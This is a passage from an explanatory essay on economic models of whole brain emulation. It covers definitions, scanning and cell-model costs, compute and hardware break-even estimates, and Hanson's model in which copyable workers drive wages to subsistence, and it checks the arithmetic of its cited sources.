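# Economic models of whole brain emulation and what they imply for the timing and strategy of AI

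## What is whole brain emulation, and what should an economic model of it explain?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and connections, and run it. If the model were good enough, it would remember, respond and work much as the scanned person would have. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. The most advanced attempts so far have been on worms, fish larvae and flies. Older writers call the procedure "uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting worker an "em".

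The usual definitions come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that the two wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop there in May 2007. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Take any system whose internal state x changes by a rule f, which depends on the present state and the input I, and which produces an output O by a rule g:

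x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system simulates this one if it starts in a similar state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates this one only if it also produces those outputs through the same internal steps, meaning that its state changes by the rule f, perhaps with the states relabelled.

No model of a brain could meet a strict standard of matching the original exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the copy and the original can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original might well have done. An employer would hardly notice the difference, since people don't act exactly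 the same way each time either.

### How emulation differs from other AI

AI built from scratch is AI that people design or train without copying a brain, such as today's large language models. These models can look like emulations from the outside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

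Brain-inspired AI (also called neuromorphic AI) lies in between, using some of the brain's workings without copying a particular person's brain. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe it as a partial brain emulation, such as a system with human patterns of thought but without human motivations. According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he treats the copying as a matter of degree, from a very close copy, which is an emulation, to an AI that uses only a few key insights about brains and might be very unlike a human.

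This difference matters to economists because an emulation of an experienced nurse comes with the nurse's training, habits and common sense. A brain-inspired system has only the features its builders managed to copy from the brain, and someone still has to find out what it can do.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the criteria for a successful emulation, from a "parts list" of the brain up to an emulation that is conscious or counts as the same person as the original. Economic models need a level of success well below the highest, at which an emulation can fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a normally human job. Sandberg and Bostrom think that reaching this level doesn't depend on any strong metaphysical assumption, so an economist can work out wages without settling whether emulations are conscious.

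### The three inputs

An emulation needs a scan, cell models and the computing power to run the simulation. The scan records one brain's cells and connections. The cell models describe how each type of cell and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) responds to signals and changes over time.

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work slightly differently, into scanning, translation and simulation. Their "translation" covers both tracing the cells through millions of images and finding the rules those cells obey. These jobs are worth separating because tracing is a large industrial task that completes the scan, while finding the rules is a scientific problem that money may not solve on schedule. Zanichelli and colleagues add that researchers need recordings from living brains to set the parameters of the cell models and to check the finished model against a real animal.

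A scan alone isn't enough to emulate a brain, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. Biologists published the complete wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and computing power is no obstacle for so few. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior were still missing. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings covered only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

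One attraction of the approach is that it requires little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules that update them, but not an explanation of how those parts produce intelligence. Engineers still need some understanding, if only to tell which data matter.

### How much detail?

What a scan must show, what the cell models must contain and how much computing the emulation takes all depend on how finely one has to model the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a scale of eleven levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Near the top, a model contains little more than which regions or groups of neurons connect to which. In the middle it follows the electrical behaviour of single cells. Further down come chemical concentrations, then proteins, and finally individual molecules and quantum effects. These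 are their estimates for running one human brain in real time, for six of the eleven levels:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Storage (terabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, changing state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
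| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 10 | Also the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The arithmetic behind the table is simple multiplication. At level 5 the model cuts the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments, spends about 1,000 operations on each, and does so 10,000 times a second, which makes 10²². (At level 4 the factors that Sandberg and Bostrom print actually multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times their stated total. They call all of these order-of-magnitude estimates, and "quite debatable".)

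An informal poll at the workshop pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped a coarser model would do, and two thought early emulations might need levels 8 or 9. For levels 4 to 6, the consensus was that a scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. These were the opinions of a small group of invited experts, and the choice of level matters a great deal because level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

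### Is it possible at all?

Everything above depends on scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom list as an assumption. It means that at some level of detail, one can replace everything smaller with a simple summary and still get the right behaviour. They write that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

The physicist Richard Jones doubts the assumption. In *Your mind will not be uploaded* he compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. Engineers can predict what the processor will do without following its electrons, because its designers chose circuit elements with sharp thresholds that keep the logic separate from the physics. Brains evolved rather than being designed, so there is no reason to expect the same separation in them. Signals in a brain constantly change its hardware, strengthening some synapses and weakening others. Ion channels, the release of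 neurotransmitters and the formation of memories all depend on proteins that change shape, so Jones takes the molecule, rather than the neuron, to be the basic unit of information processing. A faithful model would therefore need molecular detail, and in *Could we upload a brain to a computer*, in The Conversation, he concludes that no conceivable increase in computer power will allow that. He is confident that nobody alive now will be uploaded and, less confidently, doubts that anyone ever will be.

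Hanson answers in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that people have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems while ignoring molecules. He adds that randomness, which Jones stresses, is easy to put into a program. He also says that most people who expect emulations expect the scans to record a lot of chemistry.

Hanson seems to be right on the general question. The brain works through molecules, but that doesn't show that a model has to follow each one. Level 6 already includes chemistry, in the form of concentrations, and needs eighteen orders of magnitude less computing power than level 10. But Jones's narrower point is harder to dismiss. The equations for a synapse contain parameters that differ from one synapse to the next and drift over time, and a wiring diagram doesn't supply them. Zanichelli and colleagues confirm that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved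 problem, and they regard the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question.

For an economic model, most of this doubt is about how much computing an emulation needs. If the right level turns out to be 7 instead of 5, that amount rises ten-thousandfold, but the reasoning about wages or growth doesn't change. The models have nothing to describe only if no level is workable.

### Why economists took an interest

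Forecasts about advanced AI usually fail because forecasters don't know what the AI would be like. Modellers have a decent idea of what an emulation would be like, because it copies a worker whose abilities are already known. Employers know what a good tax lawyer can do and what they pay for one, and an emulation of that lawyer should be able to do the same things.

People can also copy an emulated worker. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. By contrast, each new human worker takes some twenty years to raise and teach.

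An analyst can itemise most of the cost of whole brain emulation. Microscope time, image tracing and computer hardware all have prices, and Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Cell models are harder to cost. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that extra funding can scale up scanning or computing fairly easily, but is less effective at filling gaps in neuroscience.

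A few ideas from introductory economics do most of the work in these models.

Emulation has a fixed cost, for the research and the scan, and a running cost, for the hardware and electricity each copy uses. Films have the same two kinds of cost. A studio pays once to make a film, and cinemas then pay for rent and staff every hour they show it. If the film cost $50 million, each ticket has to recover $50 of that with a million viewers, but only $1 with 50 million. The cinema's hourly costs don't shrink in the same way.

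If anyone may park a coffee cart in a busy square, more carts will come until the takings of one more cart just cover its running costs. Economists call this free entry. If anyone may likewise run copies of a skilled worker, the number of copies will grow until the wage of one more copy just covers the cost of running it.

*Substitutes and complements.* When bus fares fall, fewer people take taxis, because a bus ride is a substitute for a taxi ride. When printers become cheaper, people buy more ink, because ink is a complement to printers. Cheap emulated accountants would substitute for human accountants. They would complement the electricity and computer chips they run on, and any human work they could not do.

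### Where the question came from

Hanson (1994) gave an early economic analysis of whole brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First*. He supposed that people learn to model small units of the brain before they learn to build human-level AI. He argued that uploads would then reproduce quickly, and that wages would fall while total wealth rose.

Eighteen years later the subject turned up in a different setting. Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a list of 25 strategic questions under the title *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In question 12 he asks how to develop microeconomic models of emulations and of self-improving systems, meaning models that start from the costs and choices of individual firms and workers. Three of his other questions explain why someone worried about AI would want such models:

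- Question 2 is about differential technological development, the policy of speeding up some technologies relative to others. Should people "push" on emulation or not?
- Question 15 is how strongly neuroscience feeds into AI rather than into brain emulation.
- Question 16 is whether there is a safe way to do uploads, one where they don't turn into neuromorphic AI.

The answer to question 2 depends on the answers to the other three. A donor who funds brain scanning hoping for emulations may get brain-inspired AI instead, depending partly on which becomes profitable first.

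"Economic model of emulation" can therefore mean quite different things, and a modeller might be trying to predict any of these:

- **Cost:** what it takes to develop the technology, scan a brain and run each copy.
- **Market outcome:** how many copies people would run, what the copies and ordinary workers would earn, and how fast the economy would grow.
- **Arrival date:** when the last of the three inputs becomes good enough.
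- **Order of arrival:** whether emulation comes before or after AI built from scratch.

A modeller can be right about one of these questions and wrong about the others. Hanson's 1994 paper "If Uploads Come First" is about the market outcome and takes the order of arrival as given. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated computing needs and earliest dates, and their workshop deliberately left out the social and economic consequences. Hanson's reasoning about wages could be correct even if their dates are wrong or emulation never arrives.

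The order of arrival is especially important because it can make the rest moot. A recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, covers when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether its arrival would matter. If AI built from scratch arrives first, emulated workers would enter a labour market already full of cheap artificial competitors, and the wages Hanson derived for them would no longer follow.

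## What would it cost to make and run one emulation?

A firm thinking of using an emulated worker would compare the cost of an hour of its work with what a person charges for the same hour. The fixed cost consists of D for development and S for each person scanned, and each copy has a running cost of R per hour. If developers scan P people, run N copies of each and get H hours of work out of every copy, then

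cost of an hour's work = D/(P × N × H) + S/(N × H) + R/v

Here v is the emulation's speed compared with a human's. An emulation running at five times human speed does five hours of work in one hour of machine time, so its running cost per hour of work is a fifth of what it would be at human speed.

Suppose that development costs $10 billion, that developers scan one person for $4 billion, and that each copy works at human speed for 20,000 hours (ten years of ordinary working hours) and costs $40,000 an hour to run. The $10 billion and the 20,000 hours are round numbers for illustration. The scanning and running costs are published estimates, explained below.

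| Copies | Development, per hour of work | Scan | Running | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $740,000 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $200 | $40,000 | $40,700 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $40,000 | $40,000.70 |

Making many copies of an emulation reduces each copy's share of the one-off costs to almost nothing, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running each copy. At $40,000 an hour, nobody would run a thousand copies, so nobody could spread the one-off costs across them.

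The estimates come mostly from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which builds on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The memo's author did many of the calculations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says Claude wrote most of the appendices. The calculations therefore need checking, and a few are wrong.

### Scanning a brain

To trace a neuron, a scan has to show its thinnest branches, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gaps at its synapses, which are 20 to 30 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart.

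Electron microscopes avoid this by using a beam of electrons instead of light. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every section. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one to the next. A branch one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can cut one neuron in two or join two together. Human proofreaders then look for these errors. The grey images show shapes well, but very little about which proteins are at a synapse.

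In expansion microscopy, technicians enlarge the tissue instead. They embed it in a gel that swells in water until the sample is about twenty times its original width and the synapses are visible under a light microscope. Fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins at the same time, which provides information needed for the cell models.

The mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is the obvious one to map before a human brain. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project might take seventeen. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough because of expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" from the nonprofit E11 Bio that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a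 Google Research program that does most of the proofreading.

That looks like the optimistic end of the range. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in proofreading speed was reported in a preprint and achieved on high-quality images. Barcodes help only if they get into the neurons, and the virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention as a possible carrier reaches 5–20% of the cells in a brain.

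Cost per neuron is a useful way to compare projects of different sizes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the first worm connectome at $16,500 per neuron and recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100. Mouse neurons are bigger and more tangled. Proofreading the local branches of a single cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, or $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour. At that rate, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $28 billion, yet Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at "upwards of $1 billion". Many neurons are simpler than the cell in this benchmark, which explains part of the gap, but the total would probably still be well above $1 billion. Schons calculates that a $1 billion connectome would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

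#### From mouse to human

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. Nobody has done this, although the memo reads as though somebody had. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A separate estimate in the 2025 report is 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, so the figure is at least in the right range.

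The memo estimates that the scan would cost on the order of $100 billion. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to buy, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each lasts five years, the scan would use up 38,000 of them, for a total of $38 billion to $760 billion including maintenance. The memo's estimate is therefore plausible only if the microscopes are fairly cheap.

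Expansion microscopy is further behind. The most advanced version, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Another design, ExA-SPIM, records images 56 times as fast, but too coarsely to trace neurons. The memo's figure of 16,000 microscope-years is 900,000 divided by 56, so it applies to a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution, which nobody has built. Zanichelli and colleagues regard such a combination as the clear way forward.

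The memo contains two prices for those 16,000 microscope-years, about $4 billion in the main text and $1–2 billion in an appendix, with no explanation for the difference. A complete ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000–250,000, and 16,000 of them at the top price come to exactly $4 billion. The appendix lists $0.8–1.6 billion for "scope components", which is only $50,000–100,000 per microscope. The larger figure seems to be what a buyer would pay today, and the smaller one what the parts would cost a factory that built its own microscopes. The appendix leaves the price of chemicals blank. If the tissue needs several rounds of staining to show enough proteins, the imaging cost rises in proportion.

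The same appendix contains two slips, neither of which affects the figure of 16,000. In it, technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes one millimetre wide, each of which swells to "16 cm on a side". A one-millimetre cube that swells sixteenfold is 16 millimetres wide, so the laboratory would handle a thousandth of the stated volume of gel. The appendix also allows 6.5 hours to image each cube, but that is LICONN's time for a thousandth of a cube. A whole cube would take 6,500 hours, or about five days on the hypothetical faster microscope.

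Proofreading adds far more to the cost, and neither price includes it. Reviewers of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on corrections. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or $3 trillion at $10 an hour. Even an 84-fold improvement would leave a cost of $36 billion, nine times the price of the microscopes. The memo predicts that this cost will disappear because AGI (AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do) will have taken over the proofreading, so the $4 billion price assumes a world that already has AGI.

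Storage is a smaller problem. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that the raw images of a human brain would take up 206 million terabytes if each volume element were 18 nanometres wide. Disks for that would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2023. At 10 nanometres, the images would take up nearly six times as much space, but Zanichelli and colleagues report compression methods that shrink such images up to 128-fold while still allowing neurons to be traced.

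Schons scales up roughly from the mouse, multiplying his figures by a thousand. If proofreading is almost fully automated, he estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, once the microscopes are paid for. A cautious planner would probably start from those numbers and treat $4 billion as a target.

### Finding the cell models

A scan captures the brain at one moment, so the cell models have to simulate what happens next, which gets harder over longer periods. Biophysicists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and workable ones for how synapses weaken or strengthen over a few seconds. Over minutes and hours, synapses change strength more lastingly, and over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. A brain learns through these slower changes, and the cost of working out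 the rules that govern them is the least known in the budget.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two model brains. Both models leave out the brain's slow changes, so neither could form new memories, which would limit the work they could do.

Nobody can watch the process. To find the rule for a synapse, a researcher would want to inspect its molecules, wait a day and inspect them again, but methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Neurons in a dish are easier to control, but they may not behave as they would in a brain. Rough approximations of the rules may not be good enough. The memo's author points out that antidepressants, lost sleep and even small genetic differences alter how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be coherent and still become less and less like the person it copied.

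The memo prices the problem by the number of measurements. For each one, a laboratory grows a neuron of a known type for one to three months, stimulates it in a set way, kills it at a set moment and reads out its molecular state. That costs perhaps $30–100. These are the totals for a one-year campaign, including equipment:

| Measurements | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about $5 million |
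| 1 million | about $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.5–1 trillion |

The arithmetic is correct. At half an hour per measurement, for instance, the sixty microscopes in the second row can make a million measurements in a year. It is unclear which row applies. If each type of neuron follows its own rule whatever its surroundings, a million measurements might be enough. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers might need a hundred million or more. The memo leaves this open, so its range of $100 million to $10 billion reflects uncertainty about biology rather than prices.

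Researchers could also try to compute the rules from chemistry by simulating the molecules in a synapse. In the benchmark the memo relies on, simulating ten seconds of a single signalling process in one of the tiny spines that carry synapses took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many such processes, so one simulated measurement might cost between $20,000 and $2 million. The simulation would let researchers see every molecule at every moment, which they can't do with a dead neuron, but experiments look cheaper for now.

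Most of this spending belongs in D, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules their cells follow. If each person's neurons needed separate experiments, part of the cost would move to S, and developers would have a reason to scan fewer people and make more copies of each.

Schons roughly estimates that the whole effort, from microscopes to finished model, would cost about $100 million for an animal with fewer than a million neurons, about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse and tens of billions for a first human. He warns that the mouse could easily cost ten times as much. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because developers will have to pool data from many individuals. A generic emulation would lack the training that makes a skilled worker, such as a nurse, worth hiring.

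### What simulated brains have done so far

Simulations of the worm *C. elegans* can now move a virtual body in basic ways and respond to its surroundings. According to the memo, the most advanced simulation keeps the strength of every synapse fixed, so it can't learn. It also isn't a copy of any particular worm.

Attempts to emulate the fruit fly have gone better. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model with the exact wiring of the fly's 140,000 neurons. As Schons describes it, the researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The neurons that control feeding responded at rates reasonably close to those in real flies, and the model also reproduced grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model didn't fly, learn, court or sing.

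All these models lack activity and wiring data from the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain. Schons says the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Large simulations of the mouse cortex also exist, including one on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One of the simulation's developers told the news site GEN that it was a technical feat but "only the first step".

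The most ambitious attempt at human scale, published in 2024 by a team at Fudan University in China, simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model included almost none of the information that would make it a particular person's brain. The researchers inferred the wiring from MRI scans of one member of the team, at a resolution of three millimetres, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. They tuned the model until its activity resembled real brain scans. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the match was then very close in the regions that received the input and looser across the cortex (a correlation of 0.75). The model also predicted moderately well how people would rate emotional images. These results show that it can reproduce coarse brain activity, but they don't test whether a model can reproduce one person's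 memories or skills, because the researchers didn't include that information.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, argues that wiring data are now so plentiful that the main difficulty is building and validating models. Schons thinks data are still what's lacking, above all the recordings needed to set the models' parameters. The worm is evidence for his view, since biologists have had its wiring for forty years and still can't emulate it. In practice the two views are close, because validation needs those recordings too.

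### Running one copy

The estimate of the running cost is based on the more detailed of the two model brains in the 2025 report. This model divides each neuron into five compartments, includes synapses that weaken and strengthen over seconds, and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Computing is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

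170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. This falls between levels 4 and 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1–3 petabytes of memory for a human brain, so the memo's starting estimate is reasonable. The mouse figures are less reliable. The full report gives around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, while the website gives 5–10 petaFLOP/s. Counting the neurons but leaving out the synapses produces roughly the lower figure.

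The memo measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia AI chips that rent for about $2 an hour each. An H100 can perform 67 trillion FLOP/s in the kind of arithmetic a brain model needs, so the calculations alone would require 209,000 chips. In practice, the chips would be idle most of the time until data arrived, because each synapse's record would have to be read from memory 10,000 times a second. That raises the requirement to between 400,000 and a million chips.

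Nearly all of that traffic is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, and in at least 99.9% of updates nothing has happened at a given synapse. With event-driven updating, the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how far its state has decayed since the last update. This takes about 100 operations per signal, so a synapse that receives one signal a second needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. The neurons still need constant updates, so the theoretical reduction in computation for the whole brain is about 44-fold. The memo assumes a reduction of between 10-fold and 50-fold.

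After that, memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. Every synapse's record has to be stored on a chip even when the synapse is inactive, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Adding the variables for long-term learning roughly doubles the total to 5 petabytes. The memo then reduces this, first by storing numbers with fewer digits ("half precision") and then by deleting the weakest synapses ("pruning").

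| Step | H100 chips | Cost per hour | Evidence for the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update every synapse 10,000 times a second | 400,000–1,000,000 | $0.8–2 million | Standard method |
| Switch to event-driven updating, add long-term learning | about 60,000 | $120,000 | Published tests on single chips only |
| Use half-precision numbers | about 40,000 | $80,000 | May be too coarse for the learning variables |
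| Prune about half the synapses | about 20,000 | $40,000 | Not validated for detailed brain models |

The $40,000 figure depends on every row of the table. Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful about event-driven updating than the memo's author, and expect it to save at least a couple of orders of magnitude. But they warn that it saves less in large, dense networks where many neurons fire at once, and a human brain is a large, dense network. Half precision probably saves less than the table suggests, because the learning variables may need full precision, as the memo's author concedes. In that case, the emulation would need about 56,000 chips before pruning.

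Pruning is the most doubtful step. The weakest synapses contribute least to a neuron's next signal, but nobody has shown that a brain can lose half its connections and remain the same experienced worker. Without pruning, the cost is at least $80,000 an hour.

The memo's appendix also mistakenly counts the saving from half precision twice when converting calculations to chips, which gives 5,000 chips instead of about 9,000. The total stays the same because memory requires more than 9,000 chips anyway.

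The Fudan simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because its 14,000 chips were waiting for messages from one another. Those chips were older and had less memory, but the model was also much simpler, with a little over a quarter of the synapses. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips for a human brain, and he expects them to lose most of their time moving data. So $40,000 may pay for an hour of machine time but produce less than an hour of thought.

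Running an emulation could take more than 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, along with hormones, other signalling chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

The true figure could also be far lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate, based on a survey of existing proposals, that matching the brain's abilities in a brain-like way takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is 14,000 times less, and close to the theoretical peak of one H100. If an emulation needed only that much computation, it would cost a few dollars an hour to run. But Carlsmith's estimate is for matching the brain's abilities, and no one knows how to turn a scan of a particular person into such an efficient program. One idea is distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate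 the full emulation. The memo's author couldn't put a useful bound on how much computation this would save, and doubts that it would preserve how a person's thoughts develop over months.

### Breaking even with a human worker

The memo compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. A human wage is the natural first test, though AI built from scratch may be a much cheaper competitor. To match that wage, the cost of running an emulation at human speed has to fall from $40,000 to $200 an hour. That is a factor of 200, or about 7.6 halvings (log₂ 200).

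How many years each halving in price takes depends on the part of the hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for performance, not price. Their rates can stand in for the rate at which prices fall only if each new machine costs about as much as the one it replaces. If new machines cost more, each halving takes longer. The table's last column covers an emulation that runs at five times human speed for the same money, which needs only a 40-fold fall in price.

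| Measure of hardware | Growth | Years per halving of cost | Years to fall 200-fold | Years to fall 40-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak calculating speed | 3× every 2 years | 1.3 | 10 | 7 |
| Memory size of top supercomputers | 540× in about 20 years | 2.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Speed of reading memory | 1.6× every 2 years | 2.9 | 23 | 16 |
| Speed of links between chips | 1.4× every 2 years | 4.1 | 31 | 22 |

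The top row, which people usually have in mind when they talk about the progress of computers, is the wrong one for an emulation. The answer is about 17 years if memory size determines how many chips a copy needs, and closer to 30 if communication between the chips turns out to be the limit, as it was at Fudan.

The five-fold speed-up is the memo's optimistic case. At that speed the chips have 20 microseconds for each update of the brain. The neurons' calculations take about 11 of them if every chip works at its theoretical peak, which leaves about nine for everything else, including the messages between 20,000 chips, so human speed seems the safer assumption.

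The wait also depends on the starting cost. Without pruning, the gap is 400-fold and closes in about 19 years at the memory-size rate. If event-driven updating fails at this scale, the speed of reading memory becomes the limit, the gap is 4,000- to 10,000-fold, and the wait is 35 to 39 years. Lowering the cost from $40,000 to $30 an hour, to match a worker at that wage, would take about 23 years. A discovery that brains can be emulated in much less detail could shorten any of these waits by more than a decade.

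A copy that costs $200 an hour to run and earns $200 an hour contributes nothing towards the cost of its scan. If the running cost halves again, to $100, each hour of work leaves $100, and a $4 billion scan pays for itself after 40 million hours, or 2,000 copies working 20,000 hours each. A $100 billion scan would need 50,000 copies working that long, and customers would have to keep paying $200 an hour even with that many copies of the same professional looking for work.

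## What happens to wages when workers can be copied?

Customers would keep paying $200 an hour only if nobody could offer them the same work for less. If several firms can run copies, each gains by undercutting the others as long as the price still covers its costs. Hanson built his wage model on this in 1994 and applied it to a whole society in *The Age of Em* (2016). His method is ordinary supply and demand. In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), he complained that technologists foresee inventions in detail and then rely on amateur intuitions about their social effects.

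### Copying until the wage equals the cost

In the 1994 paper, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her job, possessions or spouse. She agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

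Some emulated lawyers would refuse to copy themselves. Others would keep making copies until the wage fell to their minimum, so wages across the profession would fall to about the lowest that any of these lawyers would work for. Hanson's argument requires only a few lawyers willing to do this, but enough that they couldn't agree among themselves to keep wages up.

Suppose that human lawyers earn $40 an hour and that running another copy of an emulated lawyer costs $5 an hour, including hardware rent. (The $40,000 an hour estimated above would have to fall by a factor of 8,000 before this example applied.) Whoever runs the first copy can hire it out at $39 and keep $34, which attracts competitors with copies of their own. As more copies look for work, employers have less valuable work for each additional one, so the wage falls. At $20, another copy still makes a profit of $15 an hour, so people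 keep adding copies until the wage reaches $5. If it falls to $4, they switch copies off until it recovers.

A human lawyer now earns $5 for the same hour's work. In Hanson's model, wages depend on work done rather than time spent, so a human who does twice as much work per hour as a copy can still charge $10 an hour.

How fast wages can fall is limited by how fast factories build the hardware. If only a thousand suitable computers exist, people who want to run copies will bid up the rent until a copy costs about $40 an hour. The wage then stays near $40, and the owners of the computers collect the difference. As factories build more computers, the rent and the wage fall together towards $5. In an article for the Angle Journal (2015), Hanson expects the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories can make hardware, so he thinks wages would fall quickly.

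He gave Gizmodo a fuller version of the rule. As an hourly sum it is

wage = hardware and power + training cost / (copies × hours each works) + margin

The margin is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. It could be large at first, because few people who are good at their work would do it for bare subsistence. Hanson expects selection to shrink it, because people who accept low pay would make more copies of themselves, and investors would seek them out as the most likely to repay a loan. This is the most speculative step in the model, though it requires only a handful of people, out of billions, who are both very able and content with very little.

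A subsistence wage also has to cover the hours when a copy isn't working. An emulation that costs $5 an hour to run all day but works only eight hours needs $15 for each hour of work. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a plumber who avoids most of this cost. Each morning he splits into a thousand copies, and each does one two-hour job. Then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. Together they do 2,000 hours of work for 22 hours of rest, which lowers the subsistence wage to about $5.06 an hour.

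The surviving copy remembers a leisurely life, but 999 copies end every day. Hanson supposes that some people would see this as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and that selection would favour these people. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom also expects people to find it convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, which in a sense kills a person.

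### Why a few people could supply most of the workers

Suppose training a lawyer costs $1 million and each copy then works 10,000 hours. With a single copy, training adds $100 to the cost of each hour. With 1,000 copies, it adds 10 cents, and the wage settles at about $5.10.

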